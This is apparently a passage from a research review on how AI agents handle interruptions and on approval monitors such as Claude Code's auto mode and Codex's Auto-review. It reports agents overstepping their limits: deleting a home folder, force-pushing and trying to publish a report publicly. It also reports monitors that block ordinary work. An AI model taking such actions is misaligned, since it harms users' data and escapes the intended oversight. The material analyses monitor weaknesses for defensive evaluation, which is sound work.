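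| Model | Successes without message | Successes with message | Successes lost | Change in actions per task | Change in output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 | 1 of 22 (5%) | −1.0 | +138 (8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | 4 of 22 (18%) | +0.8 | +671 (22%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.0 | +1,699 (44%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 | 5 of 19 (26%) | +0.2 | +186 (20%) |
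| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 | 2 of 14 (14%) | +0.4 | +38 (13%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 | 5 of 14 (36%) | −0.5 | +89 (3%) |

The agents generally did not start over. They took about as many actions as before, and most of those that recovered did so within ten actions of the message. Opus had finished about 50 percent of tasks after ten actions and only 55 percent after 30. The agents used the extra tokens mainly on tasks they failed both with and without the message. Haiku used 2,624 more tokens per task on these. When users corrected a mistake or dropped a condition instead, most of the models used fewer tokens than they did without the message.

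In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a place in Pittsburgh. The agent received the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. It had kept its place in the task but continued to rely on work that the message had made out of date.

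The runs that would have succeeded without the message are the closest in this study to runs with a false alarm. Across the six models, 20 of these 105 runs (19 percent) failed after the message. The figures for single models are very uncertain. Mistral's five failures in 14 runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent. Zou and colleagues don't report continuing the runs a second time without the message, so some of the failures may be ordinary variation between runs.

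There is more data from the requests with an unnecessary condition, because agents often succeeded despite it. Here the message spoiled 45 of 203 successes, or 22 percent, ranging from 12 percent for Opus to 48 percent for Mistral. (The caption of that table swaps the labels for gains and losses, but only the labels used in the main text fit the reported success rates.)

However, these messages came from the user, were true, and usually contained something the agent needed. A false alarm could easily do more harm because it reports a problem that doesn't exist. It could also do less harm if the agent checks its work, finds no problem and continues, because the agent then has no new request to fit into its plan.

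The benchmark also lacks a run in which the agent had the complete request from the start, so it shows that missing information helps when it arrives, but not how much worse it is to receive it late. The tests of timing partly answer this. Opus finished 47 percent of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57 percent when it came four-fifths of the way through, while Sonnet went from 47 to 42 percent. Zou and colleagues conclude that larger models do better when the message comes late and smaller ones do worse. The evidence on the smaller models is doubtful, though, because several rows of results are identical for different models.

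Agents could also handle more than one message. When three messages each supplied part of the correct request, Opus's score rose from 5 percent with no messages to 21 percent after the first, 36 after the second and 42 after the third. DeepSeek's score fell after the third message, but only by one task. Zou and colleagues take the drop as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones.

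### Interrupting a model's reasoning

InterruptBench adds its messages between actions. An earlier study, first released in October 2025, interrupted models during their reasoning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave models such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B mathematics and programming problems, stopped them at points between 10 and 90 percent of the way through their usual reasoning, and continued in one of three ways.

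In some tests, the model was stopped while reasoning and had to answer immediately. Its answers were usually better the more reasoning it had already done. But when it was stopped early on a hard problem, it often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make the answer up to ten times as long as normal. In programming tasks, some of this reasoning appeared as comments in the code.

In other tests, models were asked to answer faster. This did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percent.

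In the last group of tests, the model started with an altered version of the problem, and an update then restored the original. When the update came late, accuracy fell by up to 60 percent. One programming problem, for example, first gave a range of scores starting at 0, and the update changed the start to 1. The model compared the update with the earlier wording and began to doubt the update. Such doubt accounted for roughly 80 percent of the errors when updates came 30 percent of the way through.

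Wu and colleagues partly remedied this by adding a few sentences after the update, in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on harder problems. Updates also usually took less reasoning than a restart. On programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B never needed more than 110 percent of its original reasoning, even when the update came late.

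The remedy would be risky for a monitor that is often wrong. Every update in these tests was correct, so accepting updates without question always helped the model. The same wording in a false alarm would probably make the model more likely to abandon good work. A monitor's messages should therefore sound no more certain than its precision justifies.

The study also used no tools, and most of its models were small open ones. Wu and colleagues expect similar problems in agents but did not test any. Most monitors wait until the model has proposed an action, so they don't interrupt its reasoning.

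### Which human findings carry over to agents

All of the human research applies directly to the person who answers the alarms. That person needs time to return to their own work, may repeat or skip a step in it, and will probably start to ignore a monitor that is usually wrong.

The memory-for-goals account applies to agents only by analogy. A longer pause makes an agent's task harder only if something outside its context changes in the meantime. The agent should therefore check the current state of whatever it is about to act on before it resumes. For example, it should list branches again before deleting them on Monday.

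The advice to interrupt people at natural breakpoints also applies to agents, but for a different reason. People resume more easily after a natural break because they have less in mind at that point. No matter how well an agent's context records what it planned to do next, the agent is easiest to pause when its files and any outside systems are in a consistent state, such as just after the tests pass.

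Agents may also benefit from something like the eight-second warning. An agent doesn't need to rehearse its goal, but before a long pause it could write down what it was about to do and what it has already sent or changed. This note would help if the system later shortens the context or hands the run to another model. Notes made a large difference in the rollback experiments, but they haven't been tested for pauses.

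It is an open question whether an agent can learn to ignore alarms. Its model doesn't change during a run, but earlier alarms and what followed them stay in its context. After four false alarms, an agent might well discount the fifth. Researchers could test this by giving an agent several false alarms before a real one and comparing its response with that of an agent that had seen no false alarms.

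## What have coding agent products learned from interrupting too often?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to stop and ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked before taking most actions outside a restricted working area. Each prompt worked as a danger alarm, but most concerned harmless actions. In 2026 each company introduced a second model that answers these prompts in the user's place. Nearly all the figures on the results come from the two companies, which sell the products.

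### How users dealt with constant prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of the prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a user who read every prompt closely would also approve most of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read those. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the two rates are hard to compare.

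The number of users who found ways to stop the prompts is better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered anything run through Python or Node, which lets the agent do almost anything. About 62 percent of users had turned the prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff similarly let Codex run every command beginning with "python".

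A needless prompt can therefore do more than waste a few seconds. If it leads a user to turn prompts off, the user also loses protection against later actions that are harmful. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access, without the restricted working area or the automatic reviewer. The agent had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. Prompt fatigue is probably one of several reasons users choose full access.

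### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic compared users with the classifier model that answers permission prompts for them in Claude Code's auto mode. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and answer the prompts themselves. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

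| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 percent. (Anthropic published the totals blocked and the counts for each way the tester and classifier disagreed. The other figures follow by subtraction.) Blocking every command that either refused would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

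Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's blocking rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with research on alarm fatigue, but part of it may be because testers who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

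People probably do better on their own projects than they did in the experiment. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code or data of their own to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, though they didn't know what the study measured.

The results also cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment, but a separate test on real work measured this for the classifier.

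### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. Auto mode handles each action as follows.

1. Claude Code first applies fixed rules. The agent can read and search files freely, because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can inspect the changes through version control.
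2. The user's own narrow permissions, such as one for running a code formatter, still apply. Claude Code ignores the broad ones that would let the agent run arbitrary code.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first gives a one-word answer, yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first answer is to allow the action, it runs. If the answer is to block it, the classifier examines the same record again, this time reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final.

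Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms and runs on only about one action in twelve. It also adds little computation when it runs, because its input is almost identical to the first stage's, so the system can reuse most of the earlier work. Anthropic describes the classifier's token use as small and, in August, stopped charging Claude Code users on most plans for it.

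In exchange, the classifier misses more harmful actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager (an invented figure). Out of 10,000 actions, the fast filter alone would stop about nine of the ten overeager ones and 849 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about eight overeager actions and 40 harmless ones. The second stage therefore avoids roughly 800 false alarms for each additional bad action it lets through. Most developers would probably accept that if the bad action deleted a scratch file, but not if it deleted a production database. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

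The 17 percent miss rate is a rough estimate. The classifier missed nine of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to spot too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code). The agent then force-pushes, overwriting the history on the server, and the classifier treats the request as permission for the force push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed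 the benefits.

The classifier's input also affects how often it raises a false alarm. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. When Anthropic tried giving it only the actions, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Giving it everything made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's explanations influenced the verdict.

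### Why a denial comes with a reason

When an alarm is raised, auto mode blocks the action, tells the agent why, and lets it try another way (block-and-continue). Anthropic chose this response to avoid bringing back the interruptions, and it also limits the damage from false alarms. Even a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent would make long tasks impractical if each one ended the session. Anthropic writes that a false alarm instead leads to "a single retry", after which the agent usually finds another path.

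In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier denied the action, and the user was asked what to do next. Ending the session would have protected the report equally well, but the user would have had to restart the agent.

After three classifier denials in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running in an automated process with nobody to ask, the session ends. Anthropic presents the limit as a safeguard against an agent that keeps pushing for something the user wouldn't want. The limit also helps when the classifier keeps refusing a legitimate action, because the agent can't correct the mistake. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, runs almost never recovered from three rejections in one turn, so handing over to the user at that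 point probably loses few successes.

When one agent in Claude Code delegates work to another, Anthropic's classifier can refuse the delegation before it happens. If the classifier finds a problem only after the second agent has finished, Claude Code passes on the results with a warning. Refusing at that point would discard the finished work without undoing anything the second agent had already done.

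Sometimes the classifier returns no usable answer, for instance because its reply is garbled. Claude Code then denies the action but displays a different message from the one for a real denial, according to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation. Similarly, when Codex's reviewer takes too long, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't mean the action is unsafe. Otherwise, the agent might give up a sound approach because of a technical fault.

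### Ten thousand actions in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review, its counterpart to auto mode, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. It must request permission to do anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers these requests instead of the user. At release, that agent used GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting. It sees more than Anthropic's classifier, including tool results, and it can look up missing facts as long as it changes nothing.

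Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, then continued by a safer path | 4 |
| Denied, then stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Codex would have stopped to ask the user 720 times with manual approval, but it stopped three times with Auto-review. That is 240 times less often, which fits the reported average of roughly 200. The sandbox reduces interruptions in both modes by letting 93 percent of the actions run without any check.

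Codex found another way forward after four of the seven denials, in line with the "more than half" that Trębacz and colleagues report for OpenAI as a whole. They don't say how many of the seven denials were false alarms. The figures also don't show whether the safer path led to an equally good result, because they are counts of actions, not finished tasks.

A second figure is closer to a false-alarm rate. Trębacz and colleagues ran Auto-review on requests that OpenAI employees had already approved, and it approved 99.1 percent of them. If the employees judged every request correctly, the other 0.9 percent were all false alarms. But people sometimes approve dangerous commands, so Auto-review may have been right about some of these, and its false-alarm rate on this sample could be below 0.9 percent. Anthropic's 0.4 percent is not directly comparable because the two products send different kinds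 of actions for review.

Auto-review also denied 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which the agent was overeager, whereas Anthropic's classifier stopped 83 percent of real ones. That doesn't make Auto-review the better check, because the two companies used different cases, and artificial cases may be more obvious than real ones.

According to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, Codex also limits repeated denials, stopping the current turn after three in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. Since Auto-review normally denies about one request in 100, ten denials in 50 reviews almost certainly have a common cause. Claude Code's limit of 20 per session has no such window, so a very long session can reach it through occasional false alarms, after about 5,000 harmless actions on average if the false-alarm rate is 0.4 percent.

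A user who thinks a denial was wrong can approve a single retry of that action. The retry goes through Auto-review again, and the reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse if the rules forbid the action even with the user's approval. Correcting a false alarm this way takes the user's attention, but unlike a general rule allowing "python", it doesn't weaken the check for later actions.

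OpenAI takes the same approach internally. According to *Running Codex safely*, its employees run Codex with Auto-review and must keep it inside the sandbox. To avoid needless approval requests, the company adds developers' usual working folders to the sandbox and allows network connections to expected destinations, so that only unfamiliar destinations need approval.

### An update that flagged ordinary work

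A check that depends on written instructions can suddenly become much more disruptive when those instructions change. Vaughan reports in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line tool on July 9, 2026, with new instructions for Auto-review. Developers then found that Auto-review treated ordinary pushes to their own private repositories as data theft. Vaughan also lists false alarms about publishing software packages and replacing old passwords and keys.

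OpenAI withdrew the change four days later in version 0.144.2. In the release note, as Vaughan quotes it, OpenAI blamed "a prompting regression", meaning that the new instructions worked worse than the old ones. OpenAI said it also restored the earlier request format and tool behaviour, so the wording may not have been the only cause. Vaughan doesn't give a false-alarm rate or say how many users were affected. By early August OpenAI had released another version of Auto-review, which Anthropic mentions in a footnote to its own announcement.

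Developers can catch this kind of failure before release by running the old and new instructions on the same sample of requests and comparing the refusals. OpenAI already had a sample of requests that employees had approved. If it contained enough pushes, the comparison would reveal a sharp rise in blocked ones. Vaughan argues correctly that no set of tests can guarantee that new instructions will be better in every case, but catching this kind of failure doesn't require that guarantee.

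A gradual release would help catch cases that a sample misses. If one user in 100 gets the new instructions first and denials double in that group, the developer can withdraw the change before it interrupts everyone else. Denials are easy to count automatically, but a rise alone doesn't show whether the new denials are wrong.

### Switching to a weaker model

Codex also has a separate check for signs of hacking. According to Vaughan, this check covers the whole conversation, and an alarm can move the work from the current model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, to the older GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. If the estimated risk is higher still, Codex hides the response and warns the user that OpenAI has flagged the account.

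Switching to a weaker model lets the agent keep working while reducing the harm it could do if the alarm is correct. If the alarm is false, the user gets somewhat worse work for as long as the weaker model runs. That can be a much larger loss than a blocked action, because the original model continues after a block.

The average loss to users depends on how often false alarms switch them to a weaker model and how much less capable that model is. Suppose the stronger model finishes 80 percent of a user's tasks and the weaker one 60 percent (both figures are invented). If false alarms switch the model at the start of 1 percent of tasks, the user's success rate falls by 0.2 percentage points (0.01 × 20). If they do so for 30 percent of tasks, it falls by 6 points.

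The second user in this example is probably a security engineer. Vaughan found at least ten complaints about false alarms on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July 2026. Many came from people doing security or infrastructure work, whose ordinary vocabulary resembles an attacker's. Ten complaints can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that it affects some users more than others. The false-alarm rate across all users could be low even if the product is barely usable for a few of them.

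OpenAI's remedy is Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies security professionals' identities once and then applies less sensitive checks to their work. Vaughan writes that they also no longer face automatic switching. However, Vaughan reports waits of several weeks, and each member of a team has to apply separately, so the programme saves time only for people who do security work regularly.

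### Supplying the facts behind a verdict

Many false alarms come from missing information. By default, Claude Code's classifier treats only the agent's working folder and repository as trusted. If the agent sends a file to the team's cloud storage, the classifier blocks the action because it has no information that the storage belongs to the user's company. In its October documentation, Anthropic advises organisations to start by listing where they keep their code and which main internal services they use, because this resolves the most common false alarms. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft such a list.

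The documentation recommends different fixes for different causes. If the agent keeps needing a blocked destination, the user should add it to the trusted list. If the user never wants to review a particular command again, they only need to allow that command. If the action was a one-off, the user can say so in the next message and let the agent retry.

Each of these fixes also removes some protection. Once the user has listed a storage location as trusted, the classifier is less likely to flag the agent for copying the wrong file there. This is a good reason to list specific locations and commands, and to have someone other than a hurried developer check the list. OpenAI similarly advises Codex users to avoid broad rules. If Auto-review keeps receiving routine requests, it recommends adding only the necessary folder or exact command to what the sandbox allows.

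Anthropic has also changed what information the classifier receives and what it permits. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives information about which changes would be lost. Before a push, it checks whether the destination is public or private, because a push that is routine to a private repository can be a leak to a public one. In March, the default rules blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch. By October, they allowed these pushes in the repository where the agent was working, but still blocked force pushes.

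Better information can reduce both false alarms and misses, whereas raising an alarm threshold usually reduces false alarms but increases misses, as with Claude Code's two stages. In a related task, automatic code review, OpenAI found that a GPT-5 reviewer that could read the whole repository and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw little beyond the changed lines. Reading and running more takes longer, however, and the delay matters more when an agent is waiting for the verdict than when a finished change is waiting for review.

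### Do developers get more done?

Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25 percent more pull requests. In auto mode, Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic.

The second figure follows almost directly from removing the prompts. It measures how long the agent keeps going, even if it is going in the wrong direction. The first figure is closer to what a developer cares about, but the developers in that comparison chose auto mode and may already have been the heaviest users of agents. A count of pull requests also leaves out their size, their quality and the time colleagues spend reviewing them.

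The same problem affects Anthropic's comparison of harm. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Serious means harm at the level of deleting rows from a production database.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose 24 sessions in each mode contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. The flagged sessions also came from different users doing different work. The result fits the experiment with planted commands, but on its own it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

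Neither company has reported a randomised trial. Anthropic could run one by randomly assigning new users to manual approval or auto mode, with the same model, and comparing finished tasks, harmful actions and the time people spend on each task. Some users would change the setting, so the analysis would have to count everyone in their original group. Otherwise the manual approval group would lose the people who turned it off, who are probably the most impatient with prompts.

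The customer stories show what people do when agents interrupt them less. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed. One agent worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Manual approval would have made that nearly impossible, because the first approval request after Zhou went to bed would have stopped the work until morning.

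At Gusto, a company that makes software for small businesses, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included a denial. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without getting in the way. But nobody has reported how many of the denials were correct, so the figure would also fit a classifier whose denials are mostly wrong.

Several of these users have kept manual approval for part of their work. When Claude reviews a colleague's code, Zhou checks the review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, approves every action that affects live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. They accept interruptions where a mistake would reach someone else or be hard to undo, and these prompts are few enough that they can still read each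 one.

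## Can a monitor tell which alarms are worth acting on?

Most approval prompts in Claude Code and Codex wasted the user's time because the actions were harmless. Even a correct failure alarm can waste effort, because the run may be beyond saving.

Suppose two runs each have an 82 percent chance of failing, and the system can hand either one to a stronger model. In run A, the agent has been looking for a file in the wrong folders, and the stronger model would probably find it. In run B, the agent has deleted the only copy of the file, so no model can finish the task. The failure estimate is right for both runs, but only run A is worth handing off.

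The intervention value is the expected utility if the system intervenes minus the expected utility if the agent continues. Utility is a single number that combines the result with the costs. In the table, a success counts as 1, a failure as −1 and giving up as 0, and a handoff subtracts 0.05. Run C and the stronger model's chances are invented.

| Run | Chance of failing alone | Chance of success after handoff | Utility of continuing | Utility of handing off | Intervention value |
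|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 90% | −0.64 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| B | 82% | 10% | −0.64 | −0.85 | −0.21 |
| C | 30% | 95% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

A monitor that hands off every run with more than a 50 percent chance of failing would hand off both A and B, although giving up would be the best choice for B. It would not hand off C, although a handoff would help.

The formula for recovery and disruption averages the intervention value over all tasks, counting 0 wherever the monitor stays silent. If a success counts as 1 and everything else as 0, this average equals the change in the success rate. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) calls the intervention value "intervention advantage" and treats it as the quantity a controller needs instead of a failure estimate.

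### Trying every option from the same point

An ordinary record of a run shows what happened after the chosen option, but not what would have happened after the others. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, obtained the missing outcomes by replaying runs. Their main experiments used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on household chores in ALFWorld.

1. The agent attempts a task, and the system records every action.
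2. The system starts the task again and repeats the recorded actions up to a chosen point, checking that every result matches the original.
3. From that point, it tries each option separately. The agent continues, an expert planner built into the simulation takes over, or the run ends.
4. It records the utility of each option, including a small charge for every further step.

The monitor learns from these outcomes. In use, it sees only the run so far and chooses one option without trying the others.

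Zhang and colleagues measured regret, the utility lost compared with the best option at that point. If handing off yields 0.85 and continuing yields −1.05, a monitor that lets the agent continue has a regret of 1.90.

They then trained several versions of the monitor, each using the same 26 facts about the run, such as the step number, the type of the latest action and the agent's stated confidence. The versions differed only in what they were trained to predict, except that the last one also needed a slightly different decision rule.

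| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, points spread through the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the handoff will succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Intervention value (the difference) | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of handing off | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Utility of continuing and of handing off, separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

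Predicting the utility of handing off, rather than predicting failure, cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09. Predicting the difference between the utilities of handing off and continuing did somewhat worse, because the difference can't show when to give up. In run B, for instance, a difference of −0.21 rules out handing off but doesn't show that continuing is also a bad choice. A monitor that predicts both utilities can detect this by comparing each with zero.

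The failure-trained monitor predicted failure fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 and estimates close to the actual failure rates. But at points where it put the chance of failure above 70 percent, handing off was the best option 46 percent of the time and giving up was best 48 percent of the time. In the second test, handing off at every point, which requires no monitor, did slightly better than using the standard version of this monitor, with a regret of 0.263 compared with 0.286.

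Calibrating a monitor's scores doesn't show which alarms are worth acting on. A calibrated score of 80 percent means that 80 percent of the runs with that score fail. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the agent's stated confidence with a standard method, which cut its average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. The rescaling changes the scores but keeps the runs in the same order. Two runs that shared a score before still share one afterwards, so no threshold can separate them.

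### A live test with 300 new tasks

In the replayed tests, the expert was nearly ideal and the monitor's choices could not affect its later inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a live test on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model. After every step, the monitor could hand off, give up or let the agent continue.

| Policy | Handed off | Gave up | Succeeded | Failed | Average utility |
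|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 0% | 24% | 76% | −0.72 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 0% | 40% | 60% | −0.39 |
| Monitor trained on failure | 48% | 27% | 37% | 36% | −0.15 |
| Monitor trained on the options' outcomes | 35% | 28% | 45% | 27% | 0.02 |

The monitor trained on outcomes handed off 39 fewer tasks than the failure-trained one and completed 23 more. It also completed 15 more than GPT-5.4 did when it took over every task from the start, so at least 15 of the monitor's successes were on tasks that GPT-5.4 failed in that setup. Some of those successes may be due to chance, but the monitor's average utility was higher than the failure-trained monitor's in all six groups of 50 tasks.

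The monitor trained on outcomes has a utility of 0.02, only slightly better than the −0.01 for giving up on every task after one step. The difference is small partly because utility falls as much for a failure as it rises for a success. If failures carried no penalty, the same results would give 0.29 for this monitor and 0.21 for the one trained on failure, so it would still lead.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the test can't separate the effect of better handoffs from the effect of better decisions to give up. The two monitors gave up about equally often, but perhaps on different tasks. A test with a fixed number of handoffs would help settle this.

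### Where the gain was small

The gain depends on what the intervention can do. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, a monitor trained on the options' outcomes lowered regret from 0.245 to 0.169. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it lowered regret only from 0.423 to 0.394, and on HotpotQA the improvement could have been due to chance.

On those last two benchmarks, GSM8K and HotpotQA, the only intervention was to have the same small model check its answer. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the check with the correct answer, the gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the check was too weak for its timing to matter. The gain on HotpotQA barely changed, perhaps because the failure score already contained most of the information useful to the monitor.

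A weaker helper also changes what the monitor has to learn. When the expert helping in ALFWorld stopped after two or three steps, only the monitor that predicted both utilities still beat the failure-trained monitor.

These results come from agents with 7 or 8 billion parameters doing short tasks, with a much better helper available. A frontier model may have no stronger model to call on. Its monitor would have to choose among corrections, second attempts and questions to the user, each with its own intervention value. How well a handoff works also depends on how much history the new model receives. In experiments with coding agents, *The Handoff Tax* (2026) found that escalating to a stronger model worked better when that model received less of the weaker model's history, while a weaker model taking over from a stronger one did worse without the history.

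Replaying is also impossible for many tasks, because a system can't email the same customer three times to compare the options. Where replaying was possible, it roughly doubled data collection time. In a separate test with four options, running only a quarter of the extra trials, chosen where the monitor was least certain, preserved 92 percent of the gain.

Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-Switch*, found a cheaper source of training data. A weak and a strong model each attempt the whole task once. If only the strong one succeeds, another model reads the weak model's run and marks roughly when a handoff would have helped. The monitor then combines two estimates:

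handoff score = (chance that the strong model succeeds) × (chance that the run has reached the point for a handoff)

The score stays low if the strong model would probably fail too, however badly the run is going. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, the weak model, with 9 billion parameters, finished 17 alone, and the strong model, with 27 billion, finished 68. Using this score to choose handoffs, the pair finished 61 at 72 percent of the strong model's cost. The best competing method finished 48 and cost more. In the training data, however, the strong model started from scratch, so its success there doesn't prove that it could have rescued a half-finished run.

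### What an early failure score picks up

The critic in the February study lowered success despite an AUROC of 0.94, possibly because it recognised hard questions rather than bad attempts. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this weakness in coding agents, using 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and agent software. The agents had attempted many tasks several times, so the researchers could compare successful and failed runs of the same task.

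They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, the model behind the February critic, to tell such runs apart after the first 20,000 tokens. It ranked the successful run above the failed one 50 percent of the time, the same as chance, and simpler methods did no better. By 60,000 tokens, one of the simpler methods reached 56 percent, but 77 percent of the runs had already ended.

A score can have a high AUROC across tasks without separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. Srinivasan and colleagues scored each run only by how often the agent had solved the same task on other attempts. The AUROC was 0.97 across all tasks but 0.50, the level of chance, within a task, because every attempt at that task received the same score.

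Srinivasan and colleagues then used recorded runs to estimate the effect of restarting the lower-scoring half after 20,000 tokens, with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task. Restarting would lower the share of tasks solved by 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points compared with letting every run continue. In 216 of 224 combinations of agent, limit and threshold, letting every run continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens. The limit accounts for part of this, since a restarted run has only 55,000 tokens left. But even without a limit, restarting the lower-scoring runs gave almost the same success rate as restarting runs chosen at random.

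All those restarts discarded the agent's work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a system that offers the agent's earlier edits to the new attempt. Srinivasan and colleagues report that this raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6 to 71.8 percent at one alarm setting. Restarting without the edits raised it only to 66.8 percent, so acting on the alarm helped little unless the new attempt was offered the edits.

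*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) proposes that monitors predict both a failure and its cause. That would help because different causes call for different responses. A restart may rescue an unlucky attempt, a handoff may help if the model is too weak, and giving up saves the most if the task is too hard for every available model. Detecting difficulty alone isn't enough to choose among these responses. *LEASH* (2026) uses a weak agent's risk of failure to decide when to pass computer tasks to a strong one, but notes that this may not work when both agents struggle with the same task.

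### Do people agree on when to interrupt?

The value of intervening also changes during a run. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao et al.) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. Half had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by around step 12, but the first visible failure did not come until around step 16. Monitoring during the runs caught between 3.7 and 8.7 percent of the failures while recovery was still possible.

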